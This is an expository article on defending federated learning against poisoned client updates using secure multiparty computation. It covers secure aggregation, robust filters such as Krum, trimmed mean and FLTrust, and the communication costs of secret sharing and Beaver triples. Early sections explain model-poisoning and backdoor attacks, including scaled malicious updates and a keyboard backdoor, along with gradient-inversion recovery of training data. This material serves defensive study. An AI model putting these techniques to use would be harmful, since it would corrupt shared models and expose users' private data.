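# Filtering Poisoned Updates in Federated Learning with Secure Multiparty Computation: Communication Costs and Trusted Parties

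## Poisoned updates and why secure aggregation hides them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Google introduced it and uses it to train the next-word predictor on phone keyboards without collecting users' messages. Banks and drug companies have since adopted it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them.

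In federated learning, a malicious client can damage the shared model by sending false updates, and a curious server can infer clients' private data from honest ones. Encrypting the updates protects them from the server but also hides the false ones. Secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output, offers a way to screen updates that nobody can read. Researchers disagree about who should run that computation and how much overhead is acceptable.

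### One training round

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang et al., 2020) divides a training round into three steps. First, the server sends the current model w, a vector of d parameters, to n clients. Second, client i runs a few steps of gradient descent from w on its own dataset to get a new model wᵢ, and returns its update gᵢ = wᵢ − w. Third, the server combines the n updates into a single vector g and sets w ← w + α·g, where α is a learning rate. Under federated averaging, the standard rule for combining updates, g is the mean of the updates, with more weight for clients that hold more data.

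In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) consider training rounds of about 10,000 phones, drawn from 10 million, and models with millions of parameters. A smaller example with five clients and a two-parameter model shows the problem. Four honest clients send (1.0, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1), (1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.0), whose mean is (1.0, 1.0). The fifth client is malicious and sends (−9, −9). The mean of all five is (−1, −1), so the model takes a step of the correct length in the opposite direction.

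### Poisoning

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that under any rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of the updates, one malicious client can force the result to be any vector U. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may misbehave in any way.) If all weights are 1/n, the client multiplies U by n and subtracts the sum of everyone else's updates. To force (−1, −1) here, the attacker submits 5·(−1) − 4 = −9 in each coordinate. This requires knowing the other updates, but honest updates are small late in training, so an attacker who treats them as zero lands close to the target.

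A malicious client can corrupt the model through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the client alters its training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it crafts the update itself. Cao and colleagues point out that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since the attacker could directly send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce.

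Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack increases the model's errors on all inputs. A backdoor, or targeted attack, makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker chooses. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant whenever someone types "my favorite restaurant is". Operators notice an untargeted attack when accuracy drops. A backdoor doesn't change accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the operator usually doesn't know which other inputs to test.

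*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that very few attackers can backdoor a model trained with plain averaging. The attacker trains a backdoored model w* that still performs well on its main task, then sends β·(w* − w), where w is the current global model and the factor β undoes the dilution from averaging. With n clients of equal weight and α = 1, β equals n, and the new global model lands near w*. One attacker, selected in one training round, brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants achieved 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while poisoning the data alone took 400 to reach the same accuracy.

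### Why clients do not send updates in the clear

A server that could read the five updates could easily discard (−9, −9), but a readable update can give away training data. In a keyboard model, as Bonawitz and colleagues observe, some parameters belong to a single word and change only if the client typed it, so the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words the client recently typed. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers images using an older observation: if only one example in a batch activates a given neuron in the first layer, the neuron's weight gradient divided by its bias gradient is exactly that example. The attack subtracts the recovered example from the gradient, which isolates further examples, and repeats. A server that only observed updates recovered 94–100% of batches of up to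 128 ImageNet images from a single update. The attack needs a fully connected first layer and an update made from one gradient step. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested the other main kind of attack, which searches for an image whose gradient matches the observed one, and judged success improbable on modern vision models even with one image per batch. It did not test closed-form attacks like the peeling one, so the two results are compatible, and the danger depends heavily on the model. Uncertainty about the danger also affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers predicted readmissions after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patients, and the pilot was not extended.

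### Masks that cancel in the sum

Averaging needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation takes advantage of this: it gives the server the sum and nothing about any single update. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues each client first rounds its update to whole numbers modulo some large R. Rounding does little harm: Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DisAgg*, found the loss in model performance negligible for a modulus of 2³² or more. Each pair of clients i and j then agrees on a random vector pᵢⱼ, with pⱼᵢ = −pᵢⱼ, and client i sends

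yᵢ = gᵢ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (mod R).

When the server adds up all the yᵢ, each mask cancels with its negative, leaving Σ gᵢ. Suppose R is 1000 and two clients hold the values 10 and 9. They agree on the mask 637. The first sends 647, and the second sends 9 − 637, which is 372 modulo 1000. Each of these numbers is random on its own, but the server can add them to get 1019, which is 19 modulo 1000.

Sending a full-length random vector for every pair of clients would use too much bandwidth, so each pair agrees on a short key and expands it into a mask with a pseudorandom generator. Phones also go offline partway through, leaving masks that nothing cancels. Each client therefore splits its secret key into shares and distributes them beforehand, so that enough surviving clients can rebuild the missing masks. However, a server could then declare a client lost, remove its masks and read its update when it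 arrived late. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second, personal mask to each update. For any one client, survivors reveal shares of either the pairwise secrets or the personal mask, never both.

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without secure aggregation. The number of client pairs is the bigger obstacle, since it grows with n² for n clients. *Turbo-Aggregate* (Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) puts the practical limit of such protocols at hundreds of users and reduces the growth to n log n. Mehmood and colleagues describe later designs in which each client sends a single message per training round. Even a perfect protocol exposes the sum, which can reveal whether a given record was in the training data, so operators often add random noise (differential privacy).

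### The conflict

In the example, secure aggregation gives the server the sum (−5, −5). Five clients that each sent (−1, −1) would produce the same sum. The server cannot distinguish the two cases from the sum alone, so it cannot identify which client to exclude.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted early that secure aggregation "provably prevents anyone from auditing participants' data or updates". This also makes their attack easier, since the server can neither spot an odd update nor trace it to its sender. In *SAFEFL*, Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023) describe the same conflict for defenders. A filter, or robust aggregation rule, has to analyse updates individually, but secure aggregation reveals only the combined result. They found that few systems had tried to provide both filtering and secure aggregation.

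MPC can provide both in principle, because the parties can run the filter on hidden updates and open only the filtered result. The overhead depends on the arithmetic inside the filter. Adding hidden numbers takes almost no work, while multiplying them takes messages between the parties and comparing them takes many more. A filter that is trivial to run on a laptop may therefore have a very high overhead under MPC.

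### Four families of filter

**Krum and Multi-Krum** rest on the idea that honest updates lie close together. Let f be the number of malicious clients the filter should withstand. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, gives each update the score

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to gᵢ,

and returns the update with the lowest score. It needs n > 2f + 2, so five clients allow one attacker. The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the score ran over all updates, several colluders could send vectors far away, dragging the centre of the whole group with them, and one more could send that centre and win.

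In the example, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The honest updates score 0.03, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02, in the order given, and the attacker's scores 398.01. Krum returns (1.0, 1.0).

Krum keeps only one update. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, and with m = 4 it also gives (1.0, 1.0). Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove its robustness, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a filter by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between its output and the honest mean to the variance of the honest updates. With one attacker among five clients, their upper bounds on this ratio are about 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 4. No filter can guarantee a ratio below 1/3.

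**The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean** treat each parameter separately. For parameter k, the server sorts the n values that the clients sent. The median takes the middle one. The trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest values, where b is at least the number of attackers, and averages the rest:

g[k] = (1 / (n − 2b)) · Σ (remaining values).

The median and the trimmed mean can both handle any minority of malicious clients. In the example, the sorted values are the same for both parameters: −9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1. The median is (1.0, 1.0). The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops −9 and 1.1 and gives (0.97, 0.97), which is slightly low because 1.1 was an honest value.

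*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives error rates for the trimmed mean and the median. With n clients, s training examples per client and a malicious fraction a, the trimmed mean has an error of order a/√s + 1/√(sn), which is the best achievable up to logarithmic factors. The median adds a 1/s term but needs weaker assumptions about the data. These rates leave out the length of the update, d, and according to *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), neither rule's dependence on d is optimal.

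**FLTrust** judges clients against an outside standard. Someone, in the original design the server, collects a small clean root dataset of perhaps 100 examples and trains on it to obtain a reference update g₀. Each client then gets a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, clipped at zero:

TSᵢ = max(0, ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖·‖g₀‖)).

The rule rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the average weighted by trust:

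g = (1 / Σⱼ TSⱼ) · Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.

Suppose the reference in the example is (1.0, 1.0). The honest clients' cosine scores are between 0.995 and 1. The attacker's is −1, which clipping raises to 0, so the result is (0.998, 0.998). Without clipping, the weight of −1 would reverse the poisoned vector and shrink the divisor, and the result would overshoot to about (1.67, 1.67). Rescaling prevents an attacker from gaining influence by sending a very large update. Because the reference does not come from the clients, FLTrust does not inherently require most of them to be honest, but it does require a trustworthy holder of the root dataset.

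**The norm bound** is the simplest of the four. It sets an upper limit M on the length of an update. The server can ignore any update longer than M, or it can clip, replacing gᵢ with

gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / M).

The honest updates in the example have lengths between 1.35 and 1.49, and the attacker's has length 12.7. With M = 2, rejection removes the attacker's update, and the mean of the rest is (1.0, 1.0). Clipping shrinks the attacker's update to (−1.41, −1.41), and the mean of all five becomes (0.52, 0.52), which has the right direction but about half the proper length. Rejection gives the better result here only because the attacker sent an update longer than M. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows M and sends (−1.41, −1.41) from the start. Rejection and clipping both leave that update unchanged, so they give the same result. Whether the attacker's remaining influence is tolerable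 is an empirical question.

### The operations each filter needs

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust as test cases for private filtering because together they cover pairwise comparison, sorting and cosine similarity. The table gives rough counts for one training round, leaving out additions and any work clients can do on their own data.

| Filter | Multiplications | Comparisons and sorting | Other |
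|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | d for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of clients | for each client, a sort of n − 1 distances; then a search for the lowest score or scores | none |
| Median, trimmed mean | none | for each of the d parameters, a sort of n values | none |
| FLTrust | about 3d per client | one comparison with zero per client | square roots and divisions |
| Norm bound, rejecting | d per client | one comparison per client | none |
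| Norm bound, clipping | about 2d per client | one comparison per client | square roots and divisions |

For 100 clients and a model of a million parameters, Krum takes about 5 billion multiplications, FLTrust 300 million and a rejecting norm bound 100 million. Krum needs only 100 sorts of 99 distances, however large the model. The median needs no multiplication on plain numbers, but it needs a million sorts of 100 values, and under MPC each sort consists of comparisons. The norm bound also examines each update alone, without using other clients' updates or a root dataset, which matters for protocol design.

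## How parties compute on values they cannot see

How much network traffic a filter's multiplications and comparisons cause depends on how the parties hold the hidden numbers.

### Splitting a value into shares

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal the value only to someone who holds enough of them. Shares are usually whole numbers modulo some fixed R, because a share can be perfectly random only if its range is finite. Updates consist of decimals, so clients scale and round them first. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses R = 2⁶⁴ and keeps 20 binary digits after the point. The value 0.9 becomes 943,718, which is 0.9 · 2²⁰ rounded, and a negative scaled value −v becomes 2⁶⁴ − v.

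Additive sharing splits a secret into numbers that add up to it and gives one to each party. To share 6 between two servers modulo 100, a client draws a random number, say 81, and sends it to server A. It sends 6 − 81 = −75, which is 25 modulo 100, to server B. Server B learns nothing from the 25, since it would also have received 25 if the secret were 7 and the random number 82. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) defines the scheme for any number k of parties. The client draws k − 1 random numbers and computes the last share from them. Recovering the secret takes all k shares, so k − 1 colluding parties cannot recover it, but the secret is also lost if one server crashes.

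Shamir sharing tolerates missing parties. The client picks a random polynomial of degree t, modulo a prime, whose value at zero is the secret, and gives party i the value at i. Any t + 1 parties can reconstruct the polynomial, while t parties learn nothing about the secret. For example, with t = 1, the prime 101, the secret 42 and the random slope 17, the polynomial is 42 + 17z, so three parties receive 59, 76 and 93. Parties 1 and 2 recover the secret as 2 · 59 − 76 = 42, and parties 1 and 3 as (3 · 59 − 93) / 2 = 42. Phones in the secure aggregation protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues split their keys this way.

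Replicated sharing tolerates missing parties by giving each part of a value to more than one server. With three servers, the client splits x into x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and sends x₁ and x₂ to server 1, x₂ and x₃ to server 2, and x₃ and x₁ to server 3. Any two servers can reconstruct x, but a single server cannot because it lacks one part. The number of copies grows quickly. If three out of seven servers may collude, the client needs 35 parts and each server holds 20, whereas Shamir sharing always needs one number per server.

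Shamir sharing needs a prime modulus because reconstruction involves division. Additive and replicated sharing also work modulo 2⁶⁴, which is how ordinary processors calculate. Numbers modulo 2⁶⁴ form a ring, which is why many protocols have "ring" or "2k" in their names. *Multi-Party Replicated Secret Sharing over a Ring* (2023) reports that various operations run 10 to 33 times faster in such a ring than modulo a prime. The advantage shrinks as the number of parties grows, but with seven parties some operations still run at least twice as fast.

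Addition requires no communication between the servers in any of the three schemes. Suppose servers A and B hold 81 and 25 as shares of 6, and 30 and 77 as shares of 7. Each adds its own two numbers modulo 100, which gives 11 and 2, and these are shares of 13. Subtraction and multiplication by a publicly known number work the same way. The servers can therefore compute the mean of 32 hidden updates, or the difference between two of them, and communicate only to open the result, which means pooling their shares of it.

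### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplication does not work share by share. If x = x_A + x_B and y = y_A + y_B, the product xy contains the cross terms x_A·y_B and x_B·y_A, and neither server knows both factors of either one. The usual solution is a Beaver triple: shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab, none of which any server knows in the clear. The servers compute shares of e = x − a and f = y − b and open both. Since a and b are random, so are e and f, and they give away nothing about x and y. Substituting x = a + e and y = b + f gives

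xy = (a + e)(b + f) = c + eb + fa + ef.

Because e and f are now public, every term is either a public number or a public number times a shared one. Each server can compute its share of the result alone, and one of them adds ef. The table shows the multiplication of 6 by 7 modulo 100.

| Value | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| y | 30 | 77 | 7 |
| a | 12 | 46 | 58 |
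| b | 65 | 26 | 91 |
| c = ab | 33 | 45 | 78 |
| e = x − a (opened) | 69 | 79 | 48 |
| f = y − b (opened) | 65 | 51 | 16 |
| xy | 13 | 29 | 42 |

Server A computes 33 + 48 · 65 + 16 · 12 + 48 · 16 = 4113, which is 13 modulo 100, and server B computes 45 + 48 · 26 + 16 · 46 = 2029, which is 29 modulo 100.

The servers can safely use each triple only once. If they masked two values x and x′ with the same a, they would open x − a and x′ − a, whose difference is x − x′. A billion multiplications therefore need a billion triples, but if no multiplication depends on the result of another, the servers can send all their shares of e and f in one communication round.

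### Comparing

To compare x with y, the servers subtract and check the sign of x − y, which is the top bit of the result. They cannot get this bit from the top bits of their shares alone, because the lower bits may carry into it. With 4-bit numbers, for example, the shares 9 and 12 (1001 and 1100 in binary) add up to 5 modulo 16, and so do 7 and 14 (0111 and 1110). The top bit of 5 is 0. The top bits of 9 and 12 are 1 and 1, which add up to 0 modulo 2, the correct result. The top bits of 7 and 14 are 0 and 1, which add up to 1, and the servers need the carry from the lower three bits to correct this to 0.

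To find the carry, the servers add the two shares bit by bit in secret. They share each bit modulo 2, so addition is XOR, which needs no communication, and multiplication is AND, which uses up a triple of bits. The simplest circuit passes the carry from each bit to the next, which takes about 64 communication rounds for a 64-bit number. A faster circuit computes the carries of blocks of bits in parallel, using about log₂ 64 = 6 rounds and about three ANDs per bit, or roughly 190 in total.

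Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao invented, take a number of rounds that does not depend on the size of the circuit. One server encrypts the truth table of every AND gate and sends the whole circuit, and the other server decrypts one row per gate. Each AND gate takes hundreds of bits of traffic. Zhang and colleagues use ABY, a two-server framework that implements comparison only on Boolean shares and garbled circuits, so its users multiply additive shares, convert the result and then compare. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning In The Three-server Model* (Mohassel, 2022) describes the corresponding conversions for three servers.

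Rounds matter most when the servers are far apart. Zhang and colleagues ran both servers on one machine, with a round trip of about 0.1 milliseconds. Between continents, a round trip can take over 100 milliseconds, so six rounds can take more than half a second. Comparisons that run in parallel share their rounds, but a sort must run some of its comparisons one after another. A standard sorting network for 32 values makes 191 comparisons in 15 layers, which takes about 90 rounds. Computing a median over 32 clients for each of 11 million parameters takes 2.1 billion comparisons, but still about 90 rounds, because the networks run in parallel.

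Designers therefore avoid comparisons where they can. Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, train traffic-sign classifiers across vehicles using three servers. Their method rescales 1.7 million averaged values by the smallest and largest of them, and the clients do this step in the clear. He and colleagues reveal the distances between updates to one of their two servers, which then runs the rest of the filter without MPC.

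Carries also complicate fixed-point arithmetic. Multiplying two numbers with 20 binary digits after the point gives 40 digits after the point, and the servers have to drop the extra 20 before multiplying again. Two servers can each cut the last digits off their own share, and the result is off by at most one unit in the last place, except with a small probability. This shortcut fails for a value split into three shares. *BLAZE* (Patra and Suresh) reports that ABY3, a three-server successor to ABY, needs about as many rounds for this step as the ring has bits. Krum can skip the step because it compares distances without multiplying them again.

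### Making triples before the updates arrive

A triple does not depend on the updates, so the servers can make it in advance. Protocols therefore have a preprocessing phase, which consists mostly of making triples, and an online phase, which starts when the updates arrive. Yuca and colleagues suggest that a vehicle fleet could do the preprocessing while its vehicles are not in use.

A third party that all servers trust can supply the triples. Without one, two servers can make them by oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two messages and a receiver holds a bit. The receiver gets the message that its bit selects and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn the bit.

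Suppose server A holds a number u, server B holds v, and they want shares of uv. For each bit position k of v, server A draws a random rₖ and offers the messages rₖ and rₖ + 2ᵏu. Server B receives the first if bit k of v is 0 and the second if it is 1. B's messages add up to uv plus all the rₖ, and A keeps minus the sum of the rₖ as its share. For example, working modulo 100, let u = 5 and v = 6, which is 110 in binary, and let A draw 11, 40 and 72. Server B receives 11, 40 + 10 and 72 + 20, which add up to 53. Server A keeps −123, which is 77. The shares 53 and 77 add up to 30, which is uv.

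A triple needs the product (a_A + a_B)(b_A + b_B). Each server multiplies its own two shares by itself, and oblivious transfer handles the two cross terms. For 64-bit numbers that takes 128 transfers. Oblivious transfer normally requires slow public-key cryptography, but a technique called OT extension stretches a small number of such transfers into millions with fast symmetric-key operations. Each transfer then takes 128 bits for security and 64 bits for the message, since the two messages differ by an amount that A knows and one correction covers both. A triple therefore takes

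128 · (128 + 64) = 24,576 bits = 3,072 bytes.

The servers can trim this to about 2,570 bytes by not sending the last k bits of 2ᵏu, which are always zero. In the online phase, each of the two servers sends its 8-byte shares of e and f, for a total of 32 bytes per multiplication. Without the trimming, preprocessing takes about 96 times as much traffic as the online phase.

### Four security settings

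The overhead also depends on how many parties may be corrupt and what those parties may do. In the standard definitions, which Gehlhar and colleagues use, a semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate in any way, for instance by sending false shares. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, while a dishonest majority means that all but one may be.

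A two-server protocol that tolerates a corrupt server must be secure against a dishonest majority, because one honest server out of two is not a majority. Such a protocol relies on triples or something equally demanding. Three is the smallest number of servers that still has an honest majority when one is corrupt. Two colluding servers defeat either setup, but three servers include three pairs that might collude, while two servers include only one.

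Protocols against malicious parties must detect false shares. Under a dishonest majority, the usual method attaches to each shared value x a shared tag Δ·x, where Δ is a random key that no party knows. A party that alters its share of x cannot alter the tag to match without knowing Δ. The triples need tags too, which makes them take far more work to produce. Under replicated sharing, checks take less work because two servers hold a copy of each part.

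Yuca and colleagues measured all four settings with three servers that averaged two clients' updates, each with 1.7 million parameters. They applied no filter and assumed that the clients were honest.

| Setting | Preprocessing and input | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Honest majority, semi-honest | 54 MB | 54 MB |
| Honest majority, malicious | 266 MB | 133 MB |
| Dishonest majority, semi-honest | 31 GB | 162 MB |
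| Dishonest majority, malicious | 286 GB | 242 MB |

Most of the traffic in these figures comes from getting the updates into the protocol, since averaging involves no multiplication of hidden numbers. The servers generate a shared random mask for each value and reveal it to the client, which sends back the masked value. In the semi-honest setting with a dishonest majority, the 31 GB come to about 9.2 KB for each of the 3.4 million values, or 3.1 KB for each pair of servers, which is almost exactly the traffic needed for one triple. When Yuca and colleagues let the clients make the shares themselves, the preprocessing traffic of both semi-honest protocols fell to almost nothing. Adding a filter widens the gap between the settings. Gehlhar and colleagues found that FLTrust with three servers took about 3,500 times as much traffic in the most demanding setting as in the least demanding one.

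### The traffic of one private Multi-Krum round

These per-multiplication figures are enough to predict the traffic of a private filter. For example, Multi-Krum with 32 clients compares 32 · 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of clients. For each pair, two semi-honest servers compute shares of gᵢ − gⱼ without communicating, then square each entry with one multiplication. For a model of 11 million parameters, this takes 496 · 11 million ≈ 5.5 billion multiplications. The online phase uses about 175 GB at 32 bytes per multiplication, and preprocessing uses about 17 TB at 3,072 bytes. Sorting adds little traffic because it involves only 32 sorts of 31 distances.

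Zhang and colleagues built this filter on 64-bit shares as a baseline for their faster method. They measured 167 GB online and 15,974 GB in preprocessing, both about 5% below the prediction. The difference probably comes from units and rounding. If their gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes, the measurements are 179 GB and 17.2 TB, and ResNet-18, the image classifier they used, has about 11.27 million parameters with 200 classes. The table applies the same formulas to all three models they tested with 32 clients, in units of 2³⁰ bytes.

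| Parameters | Online, predicted | Online, measured | Preprocessing, predicted | Preprocessing, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 266,000 | 3.93 | 3.94 | 377 | 378 |
| 2.8 million | 41.4 | 41 | 3,973 | 3,970 |
| 11.27 million | 166.6 | 167 | 15,993 | 15,974 |

The match is so close that the baseline almost certainly uses a separate, untrimmed triple for every parameter of every pair of clients. He et al. specify a similar layout, with new random vectors for each pair. They call their protocol's overhead negligible, at less than a factor of two, but that figure covers only client uploads. They assume a fast link between the servers and a ready supply of triples. Sending 17 TB over a 1 Gbit/s link takes 38 hours, and the next training round needs new triples.

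### Masking each update only once

Each update belongs to 31 pairs, and the baseline masks it again for each of them. This repetition is unnecessary. Let X be the matrix whose 32 rows are the updates. Since

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = ⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩ + ⟨gⱼ, gⱼ⟩ − 2⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩,

the servers can get every distance by free additions from the inner products, which are the entries of the 32 × 32 matrix XXᵀ. In advance they prepare a single matrix triple, which consists of shares of a random matrix A with the shape of X and shares of C = AAᵀ. Online they open E = X − A and use

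XXᵀ = (A + E)(A + E)ᵀ = C + EAᵀ + AEᵀ + EEᵀ.

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. Only E crosses the network, so each server sends 32 · 11 million numbers of 8 bytes. The total is 5.6 GB, 31 times less than 175 GB. The rule against reusing a mask still holds, because each row of A masks one update and the servers open the masked update only once. Protocols that train models on secret-shared data have long used the same idea, masking the training data once and reusing the masked copy in every step.

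Preprocessing traffic shrinks much less. To make C, the servers still have to compute a 32 × 32 matrix of cross terms, each an inner product of length 11 million. One oblivious transfer can now carry 32 numbers at once, which spreads the 128 bits of security overhead across them and reduces the traffic to about 6 TB, or 3.3 TB with trimming. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, needs less traffic. One server encrypts its share of A and sends it to the other, which computes the products under encryption and returns 32 × 32 masked results. With Paillier encryption and 2,048-bit keys, and without packing several numbers into one ciphertext, this takes about 180 GB of traffic, but also 11 billion exponentiations.

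### Adding a third server

Three servers with replicated sharing need no triples at all. The product of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y₁ + y₂ + y₃ has nine terms, and for each of them some server holds both factors. The servers divide the terms as follows:

- Server 1 computes x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁.
- Server 2 computes x₂y₂ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂.
- Server 3 computes x₃y₃ + x₃y₁ + x₁y₃.

The three results add up to xy. Each server adds a random number to its result, and the three random numbers sum to zero. The servers can generate these numbers from keys agreed in advance, without sending anything. Each server then sends its masked result to one neighbour to restore the replicated form. A multiplication thus requires each server to send one number.

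Each server also sends only one number for an inner product, whatever the length of the vectors, because it can add up its results over all 11 million positions before sending anything. The 496 distances therefore take 496 · 3 · 8 bytes of communication, about 12 KB, compared with 175 GB online and 17 TB in preprocessing for the two-server baseline. The servers still perform billions of multiplications, but locally. Each client uploads twice as much as with two servers. Two of the three parts can be short seeds that the servers expand into random vectors, but the third is a full vector of 88 MB that two servers need, so the client sends 176 MB.

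Patra and Suresh compute inner products with online traffic that does not depend on the vector length, even if one of the three servers is malicious. *High-Throughput Semi-Honest Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* presents a protocol for computing on bits in which each server sends one bit per AND gate and nothing for XOR.

The saving applies only to filters built on inner products, such as Krum, FLTrust and the norm bound. A median over 32 clients and 11 million parameters still needs 2.1 billion comparisons. Each comparison takes 190 ANDs, so the three servers send about 150 GB between them before they swap any values into order. When two servers use a triple for every multiplication, Krum and the median cause online traffic of the same order of magnitude, but with three servers the median causes more than ten million times as much traffic as Krum's distances.

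## First position: a few servers run the filter together

In the most direct design, two or three servers run by separate organisations do all of this work for the clients. Each client splits its update into shares, sends one share to each server and goes offline. The servers run the filter on the shares and reveal only the filtered average.

Clients have very little to do in this design. In the secure aggregation protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, phones agree on keys with one another, and the remaining phones have to help when others drop out. Here clients never communicate with each other. A phone that loses its connection after uploading causes no problem, and one that loses it earlier is left out of the average. If a phone reaches only one of the servers, the servers notice when they compare lists and exclude it.

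The heavy traffic also runs between the servers, where bandwidth is plentiful. A phone with a 10 Mbit/s uplink needs over a minute to send 88 MB, one full share of an 11-million-parameter update. The online phase of a private Multi-Krum round requires 175 GB of traffic, which two servers can exchange over a 10 Gbit/s link in under two and a half minutes. The 17 TB of preprocessing takes almost four hours on the same link, but clients don't have to stay online for it. Since the servers hold shares of every update, they can compare clients with each other, and the operator can replace the filter without changing the clients' software. In return, clients have to trust the servers not to pool their shares.

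### Krum on two servers

He and colleagues' protocol uses two servers, a model server that holds the global model and a worker server that selects which updates to use. Each training round has five steps.

1. Each client splits its update into two additive shares and sends one to each server.
2. For each pair of clients, the servers subtract their shares locally and use Beaver triples to compute shares of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖². The model server sends its share of the result to the worker server, which alone learns the distance.
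3. The worker server runs the filter on the distances in the clear and obtains a weight pᵢ for each client.
4. It splits the weights into shares and sends one share of each to the model server.
5. The servers multiply the shared weights by the shared updates and add up the products. The worker server sends its share of the sum to the model server, which opens it and updates the model.

With the five clients from the earlier example, the worker server sees ten squared distances. Six lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and the four that involve the attacker lie between 198 and 203. Multi-Krum with m = 4 gives the weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The worker server might split the 0 into 37 and 63 and one of the 1s into 58 and 43, modulo 100. The model server receives the 63 and the 43, which do not reveal which client the filter rejected. It opens the sum (4.0, 4.0) and divides by four, the value of m, which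 is fixed in advance.

Because the third step happens in the clear, the servers never compare or sort anything under MPC. The fifth step needs one multiplication per parameter for each client, which with 32 clients adds about 6% to the multiplications needed for the distances. The protocol works with any filter that needs only the distances, which excludes the median and the trimmed mean because they need the individual parameters.

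He et al. prove an exactness lemma, which states that the output is identical to that of the same filter without privacy. The triples yield the true distances, so the filter receives the same input and returns the same weights, which the servers apply to the true updates. The protocol therefore has all of the filter's robustness guarantees and is vulnerable to every attack that defeats the filter. The lemma assumes exact arithmetic. With fixed-point rounding, two clients with almost equal scores could swap places, though this would rarely matter.

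Two further theorems show that the model server learns nothing about an update beyond what the final sum reveals, and that the worker server learns nothing beyond the distances. Because the distances reveal something about how clients resemble each other, He and colleagues also describe a variant with a third server that hides them. The third server receives no shares of the updates. It supplies triples and helps the other two compare hidden numbers, so that together they can sort the distances without seeing them. This variant requires more traffic between the servers.

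If a share takes no more space than a parameter, a client uploads at most twice as much as it otherwise would, because in the first step it sends two vectors instead of one. Zhang and colleagues use 64-bit shares, so for a model with 32-bit parameters the client uploads four times as much.

He and colleagues also timed one aggregation step on a laptop, with five clients and a model of 1.2 million parameters, and adjusted the times for a 100 Mbit/s link to the clients and a 1 Gbit/s link between the servers. They found that Krum added a moderate amount of time compared with ordinary training. But five clients form only 10 pairs, while 100 form 4,950, so the test is weak evidence of how long larger rounds would take.

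### Clustering, clipping and noise

Krum works best when poisoned updates lie far from honest ones, but a careful backdoor attacker keeps them close. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) assume in *FLAME* that no test will catch every poisoned update, so their filter removes the ones with the most impact and weakens the rest.

It begins with the angles between the clients' models. If Wᵢ = w + gᵢ is client i's model after training, the cosine distance between two clients is

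cᵢⱼ = 1 − ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ / (‖Wᵢ‖·‖Wⱼ‖).

The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then looks for a dense group containing more than half of the clients, and the filter rejects everyone outside it. Older defences split the clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This rejects honest clients when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also get backdoored models through by sending a few random models, which end up in the smaller group and are discarded instead.

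Next, the filter clips the remaining updates to a bound S, the median length of all n updates, including the rejected ones. As long as most clients are honest, an attacker cannot push S above the length of the longest honest update. Finally, the filter averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ·S to each parameter.

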